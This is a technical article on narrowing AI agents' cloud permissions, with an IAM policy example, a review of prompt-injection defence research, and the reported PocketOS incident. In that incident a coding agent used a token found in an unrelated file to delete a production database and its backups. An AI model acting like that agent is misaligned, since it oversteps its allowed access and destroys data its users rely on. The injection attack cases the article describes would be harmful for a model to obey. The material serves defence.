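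AWS says that no amount of prompt manipulation can get past the user's permissions. But if an administrator's agent reads a log poisoned by an attacker, it can misuse any permission that it and the administrator both have. The agent's own permissions therefore still need to be narrowed.

An agent should have its own identity even when it acts for a user. AWS advises passing the user's details as signed claims and never having the agent assume the user's credentials, so that anyone reading the logs can tell whether a person or an agent acted. When an alarm starts the agent at night, there is no user, so the agent must have its own identity and only its own role limits what it can do. The company should restrict that role to the few repairs it wants done unattended.

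### Which actions need a person

Del Rosario and colleagues recommend human approval for any critical or irreversible action, such as writing to a production database. Requiring approval for every action is safer in theory, but AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, argues that it limits agents' usefulness, according to Inside IT's *AWS will KI-Agenten von der Leine lassen*. AWS sells agent products, so it has an interest in that view. Even so, replacing one broken machine needs less scrutiny than deleting a database.

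Whether an action needs approval should depend on how easily the company can undo it, how much of the service it affects, and whether the tool service can independently confirm that it is necessary. The approver must be someone other than the agent. Requiring the caller to type "DELETE" protects against accidental deletion, but it doesn't count as approval because an agent can type the word itself.

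The tool service should also show the approver facts it collected itself, because an attacker who controls the agent can write a convincing explanation. Each approval should cover one exact request and expire soon afterwards.

A company can supplement approval with a way to stop the agent. MarketBeat reports that Delta Air Lines runs its agents under human supervision and built a switch that blocks traffic to an agent within seconds if its evaluation scores cross a threshold. Such a switch cuts short a long series of bad actions but may be too slow to prevent a single destructive one.

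### Replacing failed GPU machines

Suppose the company runs its 70-billion-parameter model on 400 virtual machines that it manages itself, instead of on SageMaker, which replaces unhealthy machines automatically. When a machine stops answering, a standard health check catches it, and the cloud provider can replace it without an agent. The agent handles less obvious faults, such as a machine that answers correctly but takes three times as long as the others, and proposes 40 replacements a month.

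The company gives it one function:

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Function | `replace_gpu_machine`, one machine per call |
| Allowed arguments | A machine identifier and one of four fault codes |
| Settings the agent can't choose | Machine type, image, network, start-up script and role |
| Required tag | `fleet` = `llm-70b` |
| Independent test | The tool service sends the machine test requests and compares its speed with the rest of the fleet |
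| Role it may pass | `llm-70b-server` |
| Rate limit | One replacement at a time and 12 in 24 hours |
| Approval threshold | The fourth and later replacements in 24 hours, or any machine that passes the test |

The tool service first checks the tag, the rate limit and the test result, and requests approval if the rules require it. It then starts a new machine from a template, waits until the new machine responds to requests, and stops the old one. It can't delete the old machine; a separate clean-up job does that after 48 hours, which leaves time to reverse a mistake or examine the disk for signs of an intruder.

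The tool service's role needs this policy:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Sid": "FindMachines",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "ec2:DescribeInstances",
      "Resource": "*"
    },
    {
      "Sid": "StopOnlyThisFleet",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "ec2:StopInstances",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:ec2:us-east-1:111122223333:instance/*",
      "Condition": {"StringEquals": {"aws:ResourceTag/fleet": "llm-70b"}}
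    },
    {
      "Sid": "StartOnlyFromTemplate",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "ec2:RunInstances",
      "Resource": "*",
      "Condition": {
        "ArnEquals": {"ec2:LaunchTemplate":
          "arn:aws:ec2:us-east-1:111122223333:launch-template/lt-0a1b2c3d4e5f67890"},
        "Bool": {"ec2:IsLaunchTemplateResource": "true"}
      }
    },
    {
      "Sid": "TagOnlyNewMachines",
      "Effect": "Allow",
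      "Action": "ec2:CreateTags",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:ec2:us-east-1:111122223333:instance/*",
      "Condition": {"StringEquals": {
        "ec2:CreateAction": "RunInstances",
        "aws:RequestTag/fleet": "llm-70b"}}
    },
    {
      "Sid": "PassOnlyServerRole",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "iam:PassRole",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/llm-70b-server",
      "Condition": {"StringEquals": {"iam:PassedToService": "ec2.amazonaws.com"}}
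    }
  ]
}
```

The fourth statement allows tagging only while a machine is being created. Without that condition, an intruder in the tool service could add the `llm-70b` tag to the payroll server and then stop it. AWS uses the same pattern in AgentCore's network role, which can tag network interfaces only when it creates them and can delete only those with its tag.

The policy can't enforce everything in the table. AWS permissions have no rate limit, so the tool service has to count replacements and keep the count where the agent can't reset it. The conditions also don't restrict which start-up script a machine runs, so an intruder who took over the tool service could start machines that run the intruder's code, though only under the model server's narrow role.

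The company could remove that risk by putting the machines in an Auto Scaling group, an AWS feature that keeps a set number of machines running. The tool service would only mark a machine as unhealthy, and AWS would start the replacement, so the service would need neither `ec2:RunInstances` nor `iam:PassRole`. But the group normally deletes the old machine, so the company would have to configure the group to preserve the disk.

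### What approval costs in the example

If every replacement needs approval and each approval takes 10 minutes, the delay is

40 × 10 = 400 minutes a month.

With the threshold in the table, most replacements go ahead at once. If faults occur independently and average 1.33 a day, about two a month will be the fourth or later in a day and need approval. If the other 38 machines all fail the tool service's test, approvals cause about 20 minutes of delay a month and the company saves 380 minutes.

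Saving those minutes adds little capacity, because each wait affects only one of 400 machines, or 0.25% of the fleet. The greater benefit is that the on-call engineer is interrupted twice instead of 40 times. In a service with four machines, each wait would affect a quarter of the capacity, but three replacements a day without approval would cover most of the fleet, so the limit would have to be lower.

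An attacker who controls the agent could force three unnecessary replacements a day, but would need to make healthy machines fail the speed test, perhaps by flooding them with requests. If a machine costs $50 an hour and the old and new machines overlap for half an hour, each unnecessary replacement costs $25, or $2,250 for 90 in a month. The service stays up because each new machine has to work before the old one stops. Without the daily limit, the attacker could cycle through the whole fleet.

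Faults aren't always independent. A bad driver update could slow down 30 machines in an hour, and their replacements might have the same driver. The approval threshold is useful even without an attacker, because a person has to look at the pattern before the agent replaces a fourth machine.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Most of what follows comes from the company's founder, Jer Crane.

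ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe* reports that the agent was doing routine work in a test environment when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider, but the volume held production data. One API call deleted the database and its backups, which Crane says took nine seconds.

The agent had found the token it needed in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know that it worked for Railway's entire API, including deletion, according to Crane, quoted in The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets*. Railway kept the backups on the same volume as the data, and the latest backup stored elsewhere was three months old, according to a copy of Crane's post on Readwise.

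Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that Railway recovered the data after two days. Until then, PocketOS worked from the old backup, and Crane spent a day helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

A token limited to managing domains couldn't have deleted the volume. Crane later called for tokens that customers can restrict, which suggests that PocketOS had no easy way to create one. But PocketOS could have kept its token in a tool service that only managed domains, where the agent couldn't have found it.

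An approval step in the agent's own tools wouldn't have prevented the deletion, because the agent called Railway's API directly. Limiting the agent's own identity to the test environment wouldn't have helped either, because the token's permissions didn't depend on that identity. The agent's instructions also didn't prevent the call. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment and that it had violated the principles it was given, though this explanation may not be accurate.

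Railway changed its API so that deletions take effect after 48 hours and customers can undo them until then. Its dashboard already worked this way, as Abdelwahab explains in Railway's account. The delay is a strong fix because it applies no matter who calls the API or why. An attacker could still cause an outage, but the data would survive if someone noticed within 48 hours.

The token problem took longer to address. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* reports only that Railway was reassessing finer token permissions. According to daily.dev's *Your AI wants to nuke your database*, Railway also offers agents a connection that uses short-lived tokens and limited consent instead of long-lived tokens on disk. That helps customers who switch, but an old token in a forgotten file may still have its full authority.

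### What cloud providers offer

AWS announced several products for controlling agents at its re:Invent conference, which began on 30 November 2026. Some were available immediately, but others were little more than announcements.

| Product or method | What it does | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AgentCore's rule on execution roles | Keeps an agent's privileges within its users' | Published advice that customers have to apply |
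| Passing on user authorization | Lets other services check the user's permissions | Published method that customers have to build |
| IAM Credential Broker | Issues short-lived tokens for outside systems | Public preview |
| Greenlight | Enforces rules on what an agent may do | Preview |
| IAM for Agents | Gives each agent a verifiable identity | Announced, with no release date found |
| Ops Agent | Reviews changes and helps resolve incidents | Generally available |

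IAM for Agents is the closest to this design because it gives agents their own identities. Inside IT explains that an agent with its own identity doesn't have to use an employee's permissions. ITPro reports that sub-agents get their own identities too, so a company could give a diagnostic sub-agent read access but not access to the replacement function.

However, KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) found no price, no general release date and no explanation of how these identities will relate to existing roles. It advises treating any design that depends on the product as provisional. The company can already give its tool service a separate role without waiting for the product.

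Greenlight turns rules written in plain language into fixed checks and enforces them outside the agent, where a tool service also runs. This could save the company from writing some checks itself. KBY Technologies points out that enforcing a rule every time doesn't make the rule correct. A rule that allows replacing "unhealthy machines" still needs a reliable test of which machines are unhealthy.

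AgentCore also has an identity service, which was available before the conference. AWS says it stores users' tokens and API keys in a vault, which would keep them out of project files like the one where the PocketOS agent found its token.

A company can build the same separation on other clouds without a special agent product by running its tool service under a dedicated managed identity on Azure or a dedicated service account on Google Cloud.

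An agent that works across several clouds is harder to control. Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at Forrester, told Observer that large companies will need to govern such agents as one environment, and she doesn't think the industry has fully solved this. The Credential Broker can supply tokens for Azure and Google Cloud, but each cloud still applies its own permissions. A company with machines on two clouds would need to create and test a narrow role for its tool service on each.

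## What narrower tool permissions cost, and how well they work

The function that replaces failed GPU machines does only that job, which limits what an attacker can do with it but also makes it useless for any fault its designers didn't foresee. Since 2025, researchers have tested how much legitimate work such restrictions block, mostly with agents that handle email, calendars and payments.

### What the experiments measure

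An agent that refuses every request also resists every attack, so a low rate of successful attacks means little by itself. The experiments trade off five quantities:

- attack success, the share of attacks in which the agent does what the attacker wanted
- task completion, the share of legitimate tasks that the agent finishes, with or without an attack under way
- wrongful denials, meaning legitimate requests that the check refuses
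- approvals, or how often the system has to ask a person
- overhead in time and in tokens, the units of text by which providers charge for models

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, list similar measures and find that the field has no agreed criteria. To measure wrongful denials, for example, one group counts refused requests, another counts legitimate tasks flagged as attacks, and a third counts tasks that fail because the agent never saw a tool it needed, so their percentages can't be compared directly.

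Attack success also mixes two events. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise `report.txt`, and text in the file tells it to delete the file. The model may or may not request the deletion, and the file service may or may not carry it out. Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, separates the two for each request:

C = 1 if the request is outside what the task authorises, otherwise 0

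H = C if the service executes the request, otherwise 0

C records whether the attacker misled the model, and H whether that caused harm. Narrower permissions can lower H without changing C.

To measure the effect of permissions alone, Hagverdiyev recorded each request once and submitted the same request under four kinds of credentials. One was a broad token that allowed any action on any resource, and the other three limited both. Rerunning the agent for each credential would have made the comparison less reliable, because a model may request a deletion in one run and a harmless read in the next.

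The test had 128 scenarios with file, calendar, mail and payment tools, and used five small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With the broad token, the service executed a harmful request in 8.9% to 37.8% of valid attacked decisions, depending on the model. With each of the narrow credentials, it executed none.

The models made 2,054 requests outside their tasks, and 405 of these failed even with the broad token, for reasons unrelated to permissions. Without the broad token for comparison, the narrow credentials would have appeared to stop all 2,054.

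Most other tests use AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates a bank, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and an office workspace. The agent receives an ordinary task, such as updating a rent payment, and some of the data its tools return contains an attacker's instructions. AgentDojo checks whether the agent finished the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's. Averaging results across the four settings hides large differences between them. In one test of an unprotected agent, attacks succeeded 84% of the time in Slack and 10% in travel.

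### Rules written before the task

In the simplest designs, as in cloud policies, someone writes the rules before the agent starts. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) arranges resources in hierarchies, such as year, month and day for a calendar. A permission pairs part of the hierarchy with an action, for example reading everything in March 2026.

When an agent makes a call, AC4A works out which resources the call needs and subtracts those covered by the agent's permissions. It allows the call only if nothing remains. Suppose an agent wants to read a calendar from 9:00 to 12:00 and has permission for 9:00 to 10:00 and for 10:00 to 11:00. No permission covers the last hour, so AC4A blocks the call. It repeats the check for each action, so permission to read never counts as permission to delete.

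The application must supply the hierarchy and the subtraction function, and AC4A trusts both. Sharma and Grossman demonstrate the design on a game of tic-tac-toe and a flight booking. These demonstrations show that it can work, but they don't measure how often it would block an attack or a legitimate task.

A permission on a resource applies regardless of why the agent wants to use it. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SEAgent, which tries to account for the agent's reasons by tracking how information flows. Each tool has fixed labels for properties such as whether it reads or writes, how sensitive its action is, and whether its output could contain an outsider's text. As the agent works, SEAgent draws a graph with an arrow for every call and result.

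Suppose a text message contains an instruction to uninstall an application. The agent that reads texts passes the instruction to the agent that manages settings, which tries to call the uninstall tool. SEAgent blocks the call because one of its rules forbids any path from unfiltered outside content to a tool that makes a moderately or highly sensitive change. It doesn't have to determine whether the message was malicious. But SEAgent allows any call that matches no rule, so it lets a harmful call through if nobody wrote a rule against it, whereas AC4A would refuse a call that nobody had anticipated.

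### Permissions that follow the task

Other designs work out what the agent needs for its current task. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, hide tools until the next step needs them, a method they call risk-aware causal gating. Every tool has a description of what must be true before it runs, what it produces, how risky it is, and what authorisation it requires. At each step, the method does the following:

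1. It searches for the sequence of tools with the lowest score that leads from the current state to the goal.
2. It takes the tools that could run next in that sequence.
3. It hides any risky tool whose authorisation is missing.
4. If no tool is left, it shows the least risky one that could obtain the authorisation, such as a tool that asks the user to confirm a recipient.

The score of a sequence is

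score = number of steps + λ × total risk

A low-risk tool adds 0 to the total risk, a medium-risk tool adds 1, and a high-risk tool adds 4. The operator chooses λ, the weight given to risk.

Suppose an agent can reach its goal with one high-risk tool or with four low-risk tools. With a risk weight of λ = 0.5, the scores are 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 and 4, so the search picks the high-risk tool. The gate then hides that tool, and the agent can get stuck. With λ = 2, the scores are 9 and 4, so the search picks the low-risk tools. A lower risk weight therefore blocks more legitimate work without letting more attacks through. In Iyer and Babu's tests, half of the tasks that needed authorisation failed with λ = 0.5, and none failed with λ = 2.

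AgenTRIM, which Surapani and colleagues cover in their review, also filters an agent's tools at each step.

Hiding some tools from an agent doesn't control the arguments it passes to the tools it keeps, so an agent that may send money can still send the wrong amount. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents PAuth, which derives the permitted arguments from the user's request. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of their Citibank balance from their Chase account. Chase's server uses a language model to translate the request into a short program, then derives from it the one transfer to expect. Citibank signs the balance it reports, so the agent can't alter it. If the balance is $400, Chase accepts a payment of $100 to the right account. If the agent tries to send $101 or pay any other recipient, Chase asks the user.

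PAuth works best when the request contains everything needed to derive the call. Many requests don't, such as "do what Alice's email asks". Progent, from Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, can revise its permissions as the agent learns more. A language model reads the user's request and writes rules about which tools the agent may call and with which arguments. After a tool returns a result, the model may propose new rules. A solver, a program that answers logical questions exactly, then compares the two sets. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, the new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

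A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

An update that would give the agent a new permission needs approval. For example, the agent might learn from Alice's email that it has to post to Slack, which the first policy didn't allow. Once someone approves this, a later update that limits posts to Alice alone needs no approval. If another email contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, following it would require a new permission, which the approver can refuse.

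### Results so far

| Design | Test | Attack success, without and with | Legitimate work | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow credentials | 128 scenarios, five small models | 8.9–37.8%, then 0% | None of 2,463 permitted requests refused | About 2 ms per request, or up to 24 ms with a separate policy program |
| SEAgent | AgentDojo for attacks, 214 API-Bank tasks for ordinary work | 39.1%, then 0% | Correct calls up in two groups of tasks, down in one | Similar running time without its memory component |
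| Causal gating | 80 tasks, seven models | 25%, then 0% | Every task that needed a risky tool completed | 17% more tokens |
| Progent | AgentDojo with GPT-4o | 39.9%, then 1.0% | Completion maintained, according to its designers | 6% of policy updates needed approval |
| PAuth | 100 tasks, mainly GPT-4.1 | All 634 constructed calls blocked | 71 tasks ran without asking the user, or 100 after rewording | $0.002 to $0.038 per task |

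The zeros are limited evidence of how well narrower permissions work. Hagverdiyev defined a harmful request as one outside the task's authority, and the narrow credentials blocked exactly those requests. The result shows that the checks worked as programmed, but a poorly chosen scope could have produced the same zero. Likewise, an agent under causal gating can't call a tool that the gate has hidden, so all seven models, from Claude Opus 4 to Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, had identical results.

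The 25% for causal gating is also a stronger starting point than the other figures, because it belongs to an earlier method that already hid most tools but didn't account for risk. It reflects the 20 tasks out of 80 that Iyer and Babu designed to contain a dangerous shortcut. Every attack succeeded when a simulated agent that obeyed all injected instructions could see every tool. Iyer and Babu haven't yet tested their method on AgentDojo or any other independent benchmark.

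SEAgent's effect on legitimate work varied with the number of tools a task needed. On API-Bank, a benchmark of ordinary tool use, it raised the share of correct calls from 70% to 75% for tasks with one tool and from 63% to 68% for tasks with three or more, but lowered it from 79% to 71% for tasks with two. It wrongly flagged about 5% of the tasks with three or more tools and none of the others. Ji and colleagues also tested SEAgent with its memory component, which carries information between turns of a conversation. In that test, the share of correct calls on two-tool tasks fell from 74% to 50%. They describe the average loss across all tasks, from 73% to 68%, as modest, but the loss would not be modest for a company whose agent mostly handles two-tool tasks.

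SEAgent's two false alarms on API-Bank both came from agents that read Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted. That would remove the false alarms, but anyone can edit Wikipedia, so it would also allow attacks that the rule was meant to block.

Hagverdiyev's narrow credentials blocked no permitted requests, but he had written each task's permissions himself, knowing what the task required. In his main test, he also didn't check whether the agents' final answers were correct. Refusals are less disruptive when the model can recover from them. After a refusal, Qwen3 4B always continued safely, either by taking a permitted action or by making no further calls, while Mistral 7B did so only about 54% of the time.

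He also ran six AgentDojo tasks several times each, for 24 runs per setting. With injected text, 11 attacks succeeded under the broad credentials and none under the narrow ones. The agents finished the user's task in 5 runs with broad credentials and 6 with narrow ones. Because they failed most tasks either way, we can't learn much from these runs about how much restrictions hinder legitimate work.

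### From office tools to cloud operations

None of these tests enforces a real cloud policy. One of Ji and colleagues' benchmarks is called AWS, but the tasks they used from it are about travel and mortgages, a language model simulates the tools, and they turned off policy enforcement for that test.

The blocking should also work well for cloud permissions, because a cloud provider checks requests against a written policy just as mechanically as these systems do. The added delay of 24 milliseconds shouldn't matter, since starting a GPU machine takes minutes.

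Task completion is much harder to predict. An office task often names its objects, such as a recipient and an amount, but someone who asks an agent to find out why the model server is slow doesn't yet know which machine is at fault. PAuth would have to ask the user about nearly every change, as it did for the 29 tasks whose original wording left something out. A request to replace one named machine if it runs at less than half the fleet's usual speed would suit PAuth better, but someone would have to diagnose the problem before making that request.

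Because logs can contain clients' text, a careful administrator would label them as unfiltered. SEAgent's rule against outside content would then block every repair the agent proposed after reading a log, and those repairs are most of its job. Labelling the logs as trusted would let an attacker's text through. The tool service avoids this choice because it tests the machine itself, so whether a repair goes ahead doesn't depend on the log's text.

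Causal gating can use the same test. The replacement tool would stay hidden until the system had recorded that the machine was faulty, and only the tool service could make that record. This restriction matters because when Iyer and Babu let injected text forge the authorisation, attack success returned to 25%, the same rate as without the gate.

Ji and colleagues found a similar weakness in CaMeL, a system that fixes the sequence of tool calls before the agent reads any outside data. In a simulated smart home, the owner asked the agent to give their daughter access to the front door, using an ID from a recent message. An attacker's text in the message replaced the ID, so the agent gave the wrong person access even though it called the right tools in the right order.

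In cloud operations, an agent can also bypass the checked tools, as the PocketOS agent did. Many of these designs assume that everything the agent does passes through those tools.

Many small actions can also add up to a large one. Surapani and colleagues identify limits on combined actions as one of the main unsolved problems. The daily limit in the GPU example caps repeated replacements, but it wouldn't stop an agent from combining several different permitted tools to do harm.

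### Fixed or generated policies

A policy that people write in advance produces the same decision every time, and an auditor can read it before the agent runs, but it takes work. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) warns that mistakes in such policies can create vulnerabilities or break functions, and that narrow tokens can complicate workflows and reduce an agent's autonomy.

The stronger objection is that no fixed policy suits every task. Shi and colleagues note that sending email is the purpose of one task and a way to steal data in another. A policy that allows sending email doesn't stop the theft, and one written only for reading email blocks the legitimate task. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, add that agents' plans change as they learn new facts, so hand-written policies soon become inadequate. They propose a system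 that learns its policies from the results of earlier tasks.

A model can generate a policy to fit each task, but an attacker may mislead the model. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticizes Progent on this point because its policy updates depend on tool results that may contain an attacker's text. The paper also describes Progent's hand-written policies as error-prone.

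Progent, by Shi and colleagues, has two safeguards. It writes its first policy from the user's request alone, before the model sees any outside data, and this policy by itself reduced attack success from 39.9% to 2.5%. After that, its solver catches every attempt to add a permission, even if the model has been fooled. In PAuth, if the model mistranslates a request, the resulting rules will almost always fail to match the agent's calls, so the error usually leads to an unnecessary question to the user rather than a theft.

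These answers depend on the user's request being honest, which an inference service open to the public can't guarantee. If an honest user's request is vague, the model may still write a policy that is too broad from the start.

A company can combine fixed permission limits with narrower limits for each task. Sharma and colleagues compare the two to a spending limit and an instruction. A $500 limit on an agent's payments is useful, but it doesn't mean that an agent told to pay $100 may pay $499. On AWS, the tool service's role could set the fixed limit, and a session policy could narrow it for each task. If a misled model wrote a bad session policy, AWS would still refuse anything the role doesn't allow.

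Under this arrangement, the agent still can't do work that the role doesn't allow, which is the main drawback of a fixed policy. That is acceptable for an agent that repairs machines, because it handles a few dozen faults a month and a person can deal with the unusual ones. Generated policies are much more useful for a general office assistant, which meets new kinds of task every day.

### Approvals that people don't read

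Most of these designs ask a person when the rules don't settle a question. Sharma and colleagues say that people can't realistically check a stream of low-level tool calls and so turn on automatic approval, but they don't measure this. The claim is plausible, since people also get used to alarms, as METR's staff did when they overlooked the usage errors that a thief was causing. But that incident doesn't show how often an engineer would approve a bad repair.

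The reviewer's attention could make a large difference. Under the broad token in Hagverdiyev's test, the service executed a harmful request in up to 37.8% of attacked decisions. If a person had reviewed each of those requests first and rejected 90% of them, 3.8% of attacked decisions would still have caused harm. If the reviewer had stopped reading and rejected only 10%, the figure would have been 34%.

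Progent's main test simulated a careless reviewer by approving every new permission automatically, and attacks still succeeded only 1.0% of the time. The low rate must come from the model, which seldom proposed a permission that helped the attacker, because the solver's guarantee offers no protection when every permission is approved. The result is encouraging, but a more persuasive attack could succeed more often.

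One way to address the problem is to ask users for approval less often. In PAuth's benchmark, 44 of the 100 tasks needed at least three tool calls and 26 needed at least five. Approving each call would also require users to check intermediate values, such as a balance, that they never specified. With PAuth, users approve the task once, provided that they word it fully. Progent needed approval for only 6% of its policy updates on AgentDojo.

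SEAgent can ask the user too, and it refuses the action by default. But it also offers to allow the same pattern permanently, so one careless click creates a rule that takes priority in every later decision. For infrastructure, the company should omit that option and require a reviewed policy change instead.

The company can also test its reviewers during rehearsals in a test environment by including requests that a careful engineer should reject, such as one to replace a machine that has passed its speed test. If reviewers approve most of these, the company should lower the agent's limits or have the tool service reject such requests itself.

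### Testing the trade-off on one agent

A company can apply Hagverdiyev's method to its own agent without building a benchmark. While the agent is still read-only, the company saves each repair the agent proposes, along with the result of the tool service's speed test at that moment. The company needs to save the result because it can't return a live fleet to an earlier state, whereas Hagverdiyev could reset his simulated environment before each replay.

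Suppose the agent proposes 120 replacements in three months, and engineers later judge that 108 were right and 12 were wrong. The company runs all 120 through the rules for `replace_gpu_machine` without replacing anything. The rules would have allowed 102 of the correct proposals and 5 of the wrong ones without human approval. They would have delayed or refused the other 6 correct proposals, or 5.6% of the correct ones. A broad credential would have allowed all 12 mistakes, so the narrow function prevents 7. The engineers can then examine the 5 that it would still allow. If a network fault had made healthy machines look slow, the speed test would need to rule that out.

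This record probably contains few or no attacks, so the company also has to plant some in a test environment by putting instructions in logs that the agent will read. If none of 30 independent attempts succeeds, the true success rate for attacks of that kind could still be nearly 10%, at the 95% confidence level. If all 300 of 300 attempts fail, the upper limit falls to about 1%, though an attacker who studies the function may find a method that the company never tried.
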